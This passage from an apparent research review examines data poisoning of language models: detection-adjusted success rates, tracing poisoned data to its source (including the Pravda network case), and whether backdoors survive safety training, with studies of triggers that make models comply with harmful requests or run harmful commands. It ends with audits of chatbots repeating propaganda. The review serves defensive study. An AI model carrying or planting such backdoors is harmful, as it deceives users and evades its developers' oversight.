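where $S$ of $N$ attacks succeed and detector $k$ flags $D_k$ of those successes. One attack on a classifier of film reviews had an ordinary success rate of 95.16%. Its non-detectable rate was 53.47% with a detector based on the classifier's confidence and 91.94% with one based on distance from the training data. (The paper sets the thresholds at a "99% False Positive Rate", which presumably means that 99% of ordinary examples pass.)

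Multiplying the attack success rate by the miss rate gives the share of models with a successful, undetected attack only if the miss rate is measured on successful attacks. When Sun and colleagues told their check which task to examine, it missed 4 of the 53 successful attacks and 40 of the 55 others, so 4 of the 108 models (3.7%) had a successful, undetected attack. Multiplying the overall success rate of 49% by the overall miss rate of 41% gives 20%, which is too high because most of the missed attacks hadn't worked well.

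More fundamentally, these numbers go out of date whenever someone publishes a better detector. Two of the models that Microsoft's scanner flagged were already public, and their backdoors worked on 100% and 81% of triggered prompts. If no earlier check caught them, those were also their undetected success rates until the scanner appeared. Against the scanner, the undetected success rates are zero, although the attacks have not changed.

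A combined rate should supplement the ordinary success rate, not replace it, and a paper should name the detector and its threshold. Publishing the poisoned models, as Hughes and colleagues have done, also helps because it lets others test the same attacks against later detectors.

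## Attribution: can the poisoning be traced to someone?

Attribution means identifying the person or organisation that placed the poisoned data. It comes at the end of an investigation that has to establish four different things, which people often run together:

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Outputs that others can reproduce, compared with a clean model's | The model made an ordinary error, or retrieved a false page |
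| Training data caused it | With retrieval off, a version trained without the suspect data behaves normally | The data contained honest mistakes |
| Certain documents are responsible | Removing them stops the misbehaviour, and removing others doesn't | The publisher copied them from someone else |
| A certain person or organisation placed them | Account records, edit histories, domain registrations, payments | That person was working for an unknown client |

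Most published methods for "tracing" or "attributing" poisoning identify the poisoned documents, so a developer can delete them, but they don't identify who was responsible.

### Tracing misbehaviour to training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced an early method for neural networks. It starts from a single input on which the attack worked, and gradually clears the innocent training data:

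1. For each training example, calculate roughly how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make the model forget one cluster through a short round of extra training, then test it on the bad input again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent.
4. Set the innocent cluster aside and repeat with the remaining examples until no more can be cleared.

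Across six kinds of attack on image classifiers and a malware detector, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 small photographs were poisoned. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In a test that used everyday objects such as glasses as the trigger, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

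Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, a standard tool for estimating how much each training example contributed to an output (training-data attribution). These did much worse. Less than 69% of the photographs they flagged were poisoned, and on a dataset of 1.3 million images the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days. The researchers' explanation is that poisoned examples work as a group, so each one's contribution is small and hard to measure.

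The method requires the model, all of its training data and the exact input that set off the attack. A developer may have all three, but an outsider investigating a commercial chatbot usually has only the input. The tests also used an unusually large amount of poison. The method wrongly flagged 25 of 45,000 clean photographs, and at that rate a search through 100 million documents would wrongly flag about 55,000. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that the method does worse when the training data is unbalanced, as web text is.

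Scale is another obstacle. The method took over two hours on the 1.3 million images. Claude Opus 5's training text would fill about 6 billion documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Tracing an attack through them on the same equipment would take more than a year, even if processing a document for a huge language model took no more work than processing a photograph for a small classifier.

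Sometimes an ordinary text search, a much simpler method, would be enough. If a developer knows the trigger and has kept the training text, searching for the trigger would find the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, because each contains it. But a search for German text would find nothing in the number lists that taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer in German. Removing data and retesting could also mislead an investigator in that case by implicating the clean lists along with the poisoned ones, because the German answers depended on both.

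Jia and colleagues came closer to identifying a culprit. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send changes to the model's parameters, instead of their data, to a central server. The server saves some of these changes during training. If an attack causes the finished model to misclassify an input, their method uses the saved changes to identify the participants responsible. This is possible because each change comes from a known participant, whereas a page in a web crawl has an address but may have no named author. However, a participant is a device or an account, which someone else may have taken over.

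### Tracing a false answer to a retrieved text

Retrieval contamination is easier to trace, because the false text is still in a database and the operator can remove it and ask the question again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the texts closest to the question and has a language model judge whether each one leads to that answer. It removes those judged poisoned and retrieves replacements until it has enough texts judged harmless to fill the results. They tested it against three attacks on three datasets.

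Much the same group then found that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the text and the false answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, proposed a replacement, RAGOrigin. It divides the texts into batches, starting with those closest to the question, and generates an answer from each batch until enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text in these batches on how well it matches the question and how strongly it leads the model to the wrong answer, and clusters the scores to separate the suspicious texts from the rest. They report high accuracy against 15 attacks on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts.

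Both systems need full access to the database and rely on users to report errors honestly. A user who reported a correct answer as wrong might get a good source removed. RAGOrigin identifies the texts that caused a false answer, but not whether their author was a propagandist or a blogger who believed the propaganda.

### From a document to a person

A model's parameters don't record who wrote its training data. Shan and colleagues note that tracing poisoned examples to their source requires logs of where the data came from. The logs might lead to a data vendor, a website or a breached server. Identifying the person responsible then requires the same kinds of evidence as any online investigation. That evidence can also clear a suspect, such as the advertising speculator in Carlini and colleagues' study.

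A well-documented case is the Pravda network, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. VIGINUM investigates foreign digital interference, and it began with a suspicious website, not a misbehaving model. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report in two parts, describes 193 connected sites spreading pro-Russian content. Five of them had "pravda" in their names and targeted Western countries. The investigators worked outwards from these five:

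| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The five sites had the same page structure and the same internet address, on a server in Russia | One operator ran all five |
| They shared an icon and a range of internet addresses with 41 sites aimed at Ukraine | Both groups belonged to one infrastructure |
| Archived pages of older sites in the network carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, and an email address belonging to its head | TigerWeb built and maintained the sites |
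| The network resembled Inforos, a group of sites that the US says Russian military intelligence runs | TigerWeb may have been working for the Russian state |

The evidence about who ordered the work is weaker than the evidence about the servers. The logo appeared beside the Russian words for "development and technical support", which is close to a signature. The link to Inforos is much less certain. One similarity is that both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018. But VIGINUM suggests that the head of TigerWeb was busy with another job and with launching the company, which would explain the gap without any connection to Inforos. The agency presents state involvement as a hypothesis and says that the operator behind TigerWeb is unknown.

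A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the link to TigerWeb. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found the logo on two archived pages. It also found a review in which one of the sites, crimea-news, described ordering a news aggregator from TigerWeb. The review is new evidence of a connection, but it may not come from a real customer, since VIGINUM says TigerWeb's own head was running crimea-news.

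Naming a culprit in public is also a political decision. According to Confrontations Europe (2024), the work of a committee of French government departments was decisive in the choice to denounce the network. Governments may withhold a name for diplomatic reasons, so public attributions don't show everything investigators know. France has also gone further than naming a company. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), from the national cybersecurity agency, says that in 2025 France for the first time attributed cyberattacks on its territory to Russian military intelligence.

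VIGINUM was investigating propaganda and didn't test whether any AI model had learned from these sites, but it did find a possible route into training data. In December 2023, a user cited two pravda-fr pages in a French Wikipedia article about the Red Sea, one day after the article appeared. The edit history shows the account and the time, but not whether the user worked for the network or simply believed what it published. The sites copied all their material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions, so tracing a model's claim to one of their pages would not identify the claim's author.

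### Could anyone measure the risk of attribution?

Laboratory studies almost never report the risk that the attacker would be identified, because the researchers are the attackers. Hershkovitz names attribution as one reason a technically successful attack can fail, but the memorandum's chapter on measuring success includes no way to measure this risk.

One approach would be to estimate the chance of each finding, given the ones before it, and multiply:

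$$P(\text{identified}) = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{cause}} \times p_{\text{trace}} \times p_{\text{identify}}$$

With invented values of 50%, 50%, 80% and 10%, the result is 2%. Perfect tracing of documents would raise it only to 2.5%, because the least likely step is getting from a document to a person. The formula covers only one way to find the culprit. VIGINUM identified TigerWeb without noticing any misbehaviour in a model, and a colleague could inform on the attacker at any time.

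The amount of poison should matter too, because every placement may leave a trace, so even an attack that looks cheap may leave a lot of evidence. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, placing 250 comments would take about 190,000 attempts. If each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of revealing who was behind it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 85%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since one mistake can expose a whole campaign.

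Researchers could test some of this with an exercise in which one team places harmless marked text on a closed copy of the web and another tries to identify which of several invented organisations was responsible. They should report wrong accusations, the time taken and how far each investigation got (to the account, the contractor or the client). If investigators failed in all 20 trials of a small exercise, the true chance of identification could still be as high as 14%. An exercise also can't reproduce police powers, intelligence sources or a government's reluctance to publish. Past cases don't provide a reliable identification rate either, because nobody knows how many poisoners were never caught.

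### Does an exposed operation fail?

The Pravda network kept operating after it was exposed. DFRLab reported in February 2025 that it had expanded to target countries across Asia, including Japan and South Korea. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, described continuing activity by the network's Moldovan site. The five original sites published about 1,700 articles a day in the summer of 2023. By a later count, the whole network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. These figures show that the operators kept working, but they don't measure the effect of that work, such as how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

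Exposing the Pravda network gave AI developers a reason to exclude it from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. Tilde excluded the network's domains from the training data, and the paper cites VIGINUM's findings among the reasons for filtering propaganda. Other developers can do the same using a list of the network's known domains published by the American Sunlight Project, a research group. To block the domains, developers need to know which sites belong to the network, but they don't need to identify the client who paid for them.

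The effect of the exclusion is unclear because Bergmanis and colleagues ran no tests for political bias. They acknowledge that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. The sites copied their material from elsewhere, so the same articles may remain in the data under other addresses. The researchers also removed about 5% of the Russian documents by topic, which may have caught some copies, but they accept that their strict filtering of Russian text may lose cultural nuance. They know of no earlier model whose developers filtered propaganda in this way, so other developers may still be using the network's pages. They present blocking the domains as a legal duty because, they say, the network is under EU sanctions. If that is right, exposing the network may have mattered mainly because it helped regulators and developers decide what to block.

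Attribution harms some attackers more than others. An employee who poisons a company's data, or a criminal who corrupts a bank's fraud detector, could lose all access and face prosecution. A business caught sabotaging a competitor's model could lose more in court than it gained. For these attackers, being identified may well mean the attack has failed. A propaganda operation in Russian-controlled territory has much less to fear from a French report, particularly if it can register new domains faster than developers block them.

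Some attackers want publicity. Hershkovitz points out that activists may poison models as a protest, which fails if nobody notices it. Poison Fountain advertises its campaign but keeps its members' names secret. Exposing the campaign would therefore do it little harm, but members who were identified could lose their jobs at AI companies. States can similarly hide their role in a campaign by hiring contractors. If TigerWeb did have a government client, that client could still deny involvement after VIGINUM's report, which named only the contractor.

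Attribution can also come too late to prevent harm. Someone who wants to influence a single election can succeed even if investigators publicly name them the following year. If a developer has already trained a model on the planted text, blocking the source protects only later models.

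## Persistence: does the effect survive further training and new versions?

An attack success rate usually describes a model as it was when the researchers finished poisoning it. Developers go on changing their models after that. They train them further, try to repair faults, put them to new uses and eventually replace them. Persistence is how much of the poisoned behaviour remains after such a change, and Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate measured again afterwards. If $M_p$ is the poisoned model and $\delta$ is the change, then

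$$\mathcal{P}_\delta = \text{ASR}\big(\delta(M_p)\big)$$

This shows how well the attack works now, but not how much the change weakened it. Dividing by the earlier rate gives the retained share:

$$R_\delta = \frac{\text{ASR}(\delta(M_p))}{\text{ASR}(M_p)}$$

Suppose a developer gives two poisoned models the same extra training:

| | Success before | Success after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
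| Strong backdoor | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Weak backdoor | 10% | 9% | 90% |

The success rate after further training is the useful figure for deciding whether to release either model, and the strong backdoor still succeeds five times as often as the weak one. The retained share is more useful for deciding whether this kind of training is a good remedy, because it shows that the training halved the strong backdoor's success rate but barely reduced the weak one's. Either figure can mislead on its own. A success rate of 45% could be what remains of 90%, or the training could have had no effect, while a retained share of 90% can sound alarming even if the backdoor hardly ever worked.

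Researchers should also put a clean model through the same change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken an assistant's refusals. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests might therefore seem to survive further training when the training itself weakened the refusals. In the example above, if a clean model shows the behaviour 8% of the time both before and after the change, the poison's contribution to the weak backdoor fell from 2 percentage points to 1, so the backdoor retained 50% of its effect, not 90%.

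Fendley and colleagues consider three kinds of change. Of the 65 papers they reviewed, 35 dealt with persistence despite defences, 23 with further training and 20 with a change of task. They don't include a successor trained from scratch, and their formula doesn't fit that case because $\delta$ turns one model into another, whereas a successor starts with random parameters and learns everything from its data.

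### Further training on clean data

A backdoor might survive clean training because nothing in that training corrects it directly. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples, and if none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors. But the same parameters serve many purposes, so adjustments made for other reasons may gradually disrupt the backdoor.

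In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors and then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, which few outsiders could supply.

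*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested a more realistic route later the same year. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training, making the models write gibberish, repeat private text from the prompt, or favour one product or false fact over an alternative. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not consistently increase unsafe answers.

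The fourth attack still had some effect, though. With the trigger in the prompt, the models often produced incoherent text, which the safety test didn't count as a success. A trigger can therefore still affect a model when the attack success rate is near zero. The researchers also couldn't report retained shares for most of their attacks, because they could measure those attacks properly only after post-training.

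Souly and colleagues measured their language-switching backdoor before and after further training. They planted it in Pythia using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and continued until the trigger worked almost every time. They then pretrained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps (one step is one batch of training data). The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. Since all three had started near 100%, the initial success rate did not predict which would last. The early decline did not reliably predict this either, because one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to say what made the difference because they had only three curves.

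In a related test, they trained Pythia on five batches of pure poison near the end of its pretraining schedule, then finished the schedule with clean data. Success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers success by 10 points, lowering it by another 10 takes 9,000 more steps. Extending this pattern very far is risky because only about 1,000 steps remained in the schedule. The poison had lowered near-trigger accuracy as a side effect. The same clean training quickly restored it to almost 100%, which made the backdoor harder to notice even as it weakened slightly.

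Clean fine-tuning weakened the attack more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless ones. After 100,000 harmless examples, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

These results qualify Hershkovitz's warning about "dormant poisoning", in which an adversary plants a manipulation long before it is needed and it stays inactive until a crisis. If the developer keeps training the model, a backdoor that worked nearly every time at release may have faded by the time of the crisis, and the attacker can't check without using the trigger and risking exposure. But the warning holds for a model that nobody updates. If an organisation downloads an open model and runs the same file for three years, it will still have exactly the same backdoor.

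### Backdoors that appear late

The most complete test of persistence so far comes from Hu and colleagues, who followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The researchers tested two types of trigger, here called A and B, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs:

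| Measured after | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Attack success at the last of these stages was about 101% of its level at the first for trigger A, and 80% for trigger B. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly weakened either backdoor, although one was far more successful than the other throughout.

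However, at-least-once rates can understate decay. If the chance of success per attempt fell from 20% to 10%, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%. The retained share would be 50% for the per-attempt rate and 97% for the at-least-once rate. Studies of persistence should therefore report both rates at every stage.

The controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the harmful command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test prompts without the trigger. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks if poisoned and 58.3% if clean. At the end of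 post-training, the poisoned agents got the first part of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

The measured success rate depended heavily on when the models were tested. It was low immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared. Someone who tested only the pretrained model, even with the right trigger, could easily have concluded that the attack had failed. Using that early rate as the "before" figure in a retained share would also be a mistake. If it had been 2%, the later 92% would give a retained share of 4,600%, which would mostly reflect the timing of the first test rather than persistence. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor,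 by contrast, worked almost perfectly right after poisoning and then faded, so a single early test would have made it look more durable than it was.

Persistence also depended on which poisoned documents the models were trained on. With a different set of documents but the same triggers and poison rate, the largest model's final success rates were 3.2% for trigger A and 0.0% for trigger B.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for trigger B, using one training run at each level. The final success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two rates correspond to roughly 8 and 14 successes on about 1,000 test prompts, so the difference between them is probably noise. The 20.0% may not be typical either, since it is almost twice the three-run average for the same settings. But the agents never ran the command on the same tasks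 without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor seems to have survived all three stages even at the lowest level of poisoning.

Larger models kept more of the backdoor. For trigger A, the final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. For trigger B, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but their largest model is tiny by current standards. Many developers also add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this would affect the backdoor. The harmful command was always the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more flexible behaviour, such as adapting an attack to each computer, would persist equally well.

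### Why some backdoors survive alignment and others don't

Preference training had a very different effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make the models comply with harmful requests. Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, reduced success to nearly zero in every model. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

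It's tempting to explain the difference by the preference data, but Sanderson and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and the 2024 pretraining study all used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that includes many harmful requests. The poisoned behaviour is a better candidate:

| Study | What the backdoor does | Success after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complies with harmful requests | Near zero |
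| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Complies with harmful requests | No measurable effect |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Writes gibberish | Up to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, trigger A | Runs a harmful command | 91.3% |

Training on HH-RLHF teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. It seems to have overwritten backdoors that changed those responses and left other backdoors in place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in model size and in when the researchers added the poison, and the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' larger models survived safety training. But it suggests that whether a backdoor survives alignment depends on the alignment data as well as the backdoor.

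A small experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the same idea. They treated answering in German as the bad behaviour and trained their poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which did not need to include the trigger. About 100 such examples cut the success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. Hershkovitz calls repairs such as pruning (removing parts of the network) and unlearning "immature and costly". This repair needed little data, but only because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who had never thought of language switching would have no reason to collect such examples. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested persistence through realistic safety training.

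### Has the backdoor gone, or is it inactive?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training "deactivates rather than eliminates" a backdoor. Their evidence comes from experiments that also poisoned the preference data. With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data produced almost no harmful answers. Poisoning both produced harmful answers in the larger models, but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. With DPO, the attack depended less on poisoning the fine-tuning data. In the smallest model, it reached a 92.8% success rate when only the preference data was poisoned.

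The PPO result shows that two attacks can work together when neither would work alone, so testing each stage separately can make a training pipeline look safer than it is. It is weaker evidence that a backdoor comes back after clean training has suppressed it. In these runs, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor never went through clean preference training, and the poisoned data may have preserved it rather than restored it.

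Another of their experiments is closer to a direct test. They gave a poisoned Llama model a round of clean DPO, followed by PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back. Sanderson and colleagues describe the clean stage as a filter that largely suppressed the earlier poison. For that model and attack, clean training seems to have removed the backdoor well enough that at least one later attempt to reactivate it failed. A broader test would add a small amount of new poison to clean models and to models repaired after many different attacks, then compare how quickly the two groups learn the behaviour. If the repaired models learned it much faster, some of the original backdoor must have remained.

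### The cost of repair

Further training can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, poisoned datasets of worked solutions that teach models to reason step by step. In one experiment, the poison made a model recommend a fictional chemistry textbook. The researchers then tried two kinds of further training, with different models because of limited computing power:

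| Model and training | Attack success | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, before | 81% | 86.0% |
| After more fine-tuning on clean solutions | 80% | 85.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, before | 60% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO on mathematical solutions | 56% | 61.8% |
| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% |

The clean fine-tuning did not meaningfully change the attack or the model's mathematical ability. The preference training seems to have weakened the attack, but it reduced the model's mathematical ability more. After two passes, the attack retained 85% of its success, while the model retained 80% of its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

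The loss of ability is also the more certain of the two effects. The researchers measured attack success on 100 questions, where a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop of 9 points could be partly chance. The drop of 12.6 points in ability was measured on 500 problems and is much less likely to be due to chance. Chaudhari and colleagues think the preference data contained ways of reasoning that conflicted with what the model had learned, so the model lost good and bad behaviour together. They conclude that removing the poison without this damage would require specialised preference data.

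A repair that works against one attack may fail against another. Li and colleagues paired attacks with defences designed for different points in fine-tuning, and found that a defence for one point rarely stopped attacks made at another. Results also depended on the model and on whether it had already been safety trained. Researchers who claim that a backdoor "survives defences" therefore need to name the defences, and those who claim that a defence works need to name the attacks and report what happened to the model's other abilities.

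### A change of task

Persistence can also mean that the poison affects tasks other than the one it came with. In Chaudhari and colleagues' main experiments, ten of 1,000 worked solutions were poisoned, all of them about organic chemistry. One version of the poison made the model recommend a fictional textbook in 79.0% of answers about where to learn chemistry. Another made it recommend a particular VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address) in 69.0% of answers about online privacy, although none of the training data dealt with privacy. False ideas spread less well, with the model repeating a wrong chemical concept in 43.0% of answers and exaggerating the anonymity a VPN provides in 22.0%.

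The ratio of 69.0% to 79.0%, about 87%, does not measure how much of the effect persisted, because the two rates come from different models and the researchers aimed each version of the poison at its own topic from the start. To measure whether the effect persists when the task changes, they would have to test the same poisoned model on the original task and on a new one. The experiment does show that poisoned data can look unrelated to the questions it affects, which makes it harder for a developer to know where to test.

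Whether a backdoor transfers between languages can depend on the model. Earlier work on larger models had reported that a backdoor planted in one language worked almost perfectly in others. Li and colleagues found that it did not transfer at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They also found that attacks didn't become steadily stronger or weaker as models got bigger, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in a model of another size.

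### Will the next model learn it again?

A new model trained from scratch has none of the old model's parameters, so even a backdoor that no repair could remove will be gone unless the new model learns it again. That depends mainly on whether the poisoned text is still in the training data. Hershkovitz points out that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up. If the developer instead builds the new version by continuing to train the old one, the question is again how well the backdoor survives further training. The version number alone isn't enough to tell which method the developer used.

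Planted text can stay in training data after it is removed from the web. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its articles, and a malicious edit that gets into one becomes "a piece of internet history", according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. A developer who reuses that copy for the next model will train on the edit again, but one who downloads a newer copy may get the corrected article. The edit may also survive in other datasets that include Wikipedia pages.

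Text that nobody notices can stay online for years. No one has published a survival rate for planted pages, but 88% of the images in a dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked were still online after five years. Losing some pages could still stop an attack like Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which worked with 250 documents but not with 100. If 30% of an attacker's 250 pages disappeared each year, 86 would be left after three years, and a new model trained on them would probably not learn the backdoor. If 10% disappeared each year, about 148 would be left after five years, a number that Souly and colleagues didn't test.

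Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all followed poison through the training of a single model. None of them collected the data again for a successor, but their results give some idea of what to expect. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, mixing in more clean data didn't weaken the attack, so a developer can't count on a bigger successor to dilute the same documents. Repeating the training may still give a different result even if every poisoned document survives, because success can vary widely with the random seed, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

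A successor could also pick up the behaviour from its predecessor's output through subliminal learning, since developers often train new models on text written by older ones. The two models in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment were copies of the same model, so this may not happen between models with different origins. If it does, deleting the original poison wouldn't protect the successor.

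Researchers could measure persistence at the source by placing harmless marked pages on the web, or following known planted ones, and recording how many are still in the filtered data each time a developer collects it. They would also need to count newly planted text. An attacker who edits Wikipedia once depends on those edits surviving, but an operation like the Pravda network keeps publishing new articles, so its old pages can disappear without reducing the amount of planted text that the next crawler finds.

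## Exposure: does planted content reach users of deployed systems?

Planted text can stay online for years and enter several training sets without reaching many people. Users see it only if they ask a question whose answer carries it. The exposure rate is the share of real or realistic user questions for which this happens, whether the content came from the model's parameters or from a page the system had just retrieved. Suppose that questions of kind $j$ make up a share $w_j$ of everything users ask, and that a share $r_j$ of the answers to them carry the planted content. The exposure rate is then

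$$E = \sum_j w_j\, r_j$$

Anyone can estimate $r_j$ by asking a chatbot questions and reading the answers. The shares $w_j$ are much harder to estimate, because they depend on what people ask, and the companies that run the chatbots hold the logs. Published audits therefore mostly report $r_j$ for questions the auditors chose, and readers can easily mistake the result for $E$.

### Citing, repeating, endorsing and refuting

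Suppose a planted page claims that a mayor secretly sold the town's hospital. A chatbot's answer can carry the claim in several ways:

- It cites the page by linking to it as a source.
- It repeats the claim, for example by writing that the mayor "reportedly" sold the hospital.
- It endorses the claim by stating it as a fact.
- It mentions the claim in order to refute it.

An answer that refutes a planted story may also link to the planted page to show where the story came from. An answer can also link to the page without mentioning the story. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a small test by Latvian journalists, ChatGPT in one case linked to an article about "large-scale political repression" of Russian speakers in the Baltic states but did not quote it.

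Counting links to planted sources is a poor way to measure how often chatbots endorse false claims. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) collected 416 chatbot answers to questions about false pro-Kremlin claims. Of these, 34 linked to the Pravda network and 21 confirmed a false claim, but only 4 used a Pravda link to support one. The other 17 endorsements had no Pravda link, so counting links would have missed them. The 30 answers that linked to the network without endorsing its claims were not all harmless. Only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation, and some presented the network's version as one side of "conflicting reports".

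### Seven audits of pro-Kremlin content

Pro-Kremlin content is the main test case for exposure, partly because investigators have listed many of the sites that publish it. The Pravda network, which VIGINUM exposed in 2024, is the best-known example. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of the network's sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so the site could reach more people through chatbots than through direct visits.

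The debate began in March 2025 with NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false stories from the Moscow-based network. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%. The one-third figure became well known, and Bergmanis and colleagues cite it to explain why they filtered propaganda out of their model's training data.

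Alyukov and colleagues ran their test a month later, on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They entered 13 prompts four times in each chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, through the same web pages that ordinary users see. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report from the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and counted citations of Russian state media, official channels and covert sites linked to the state.

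Three audits from 2026 each examined a specific case. The British think tank Demos chose 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. It asked models from five companies about these claims in English, French and German, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the Demos researchers, puts the number of answers at 3,000. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, studied what Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews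 cited in answers about the 2026 Latvian election.

The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. It describes a system that automatically wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five models.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | What counted | Result |
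|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | From ten chatbots | Repeating the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | False pro-Kremlin claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
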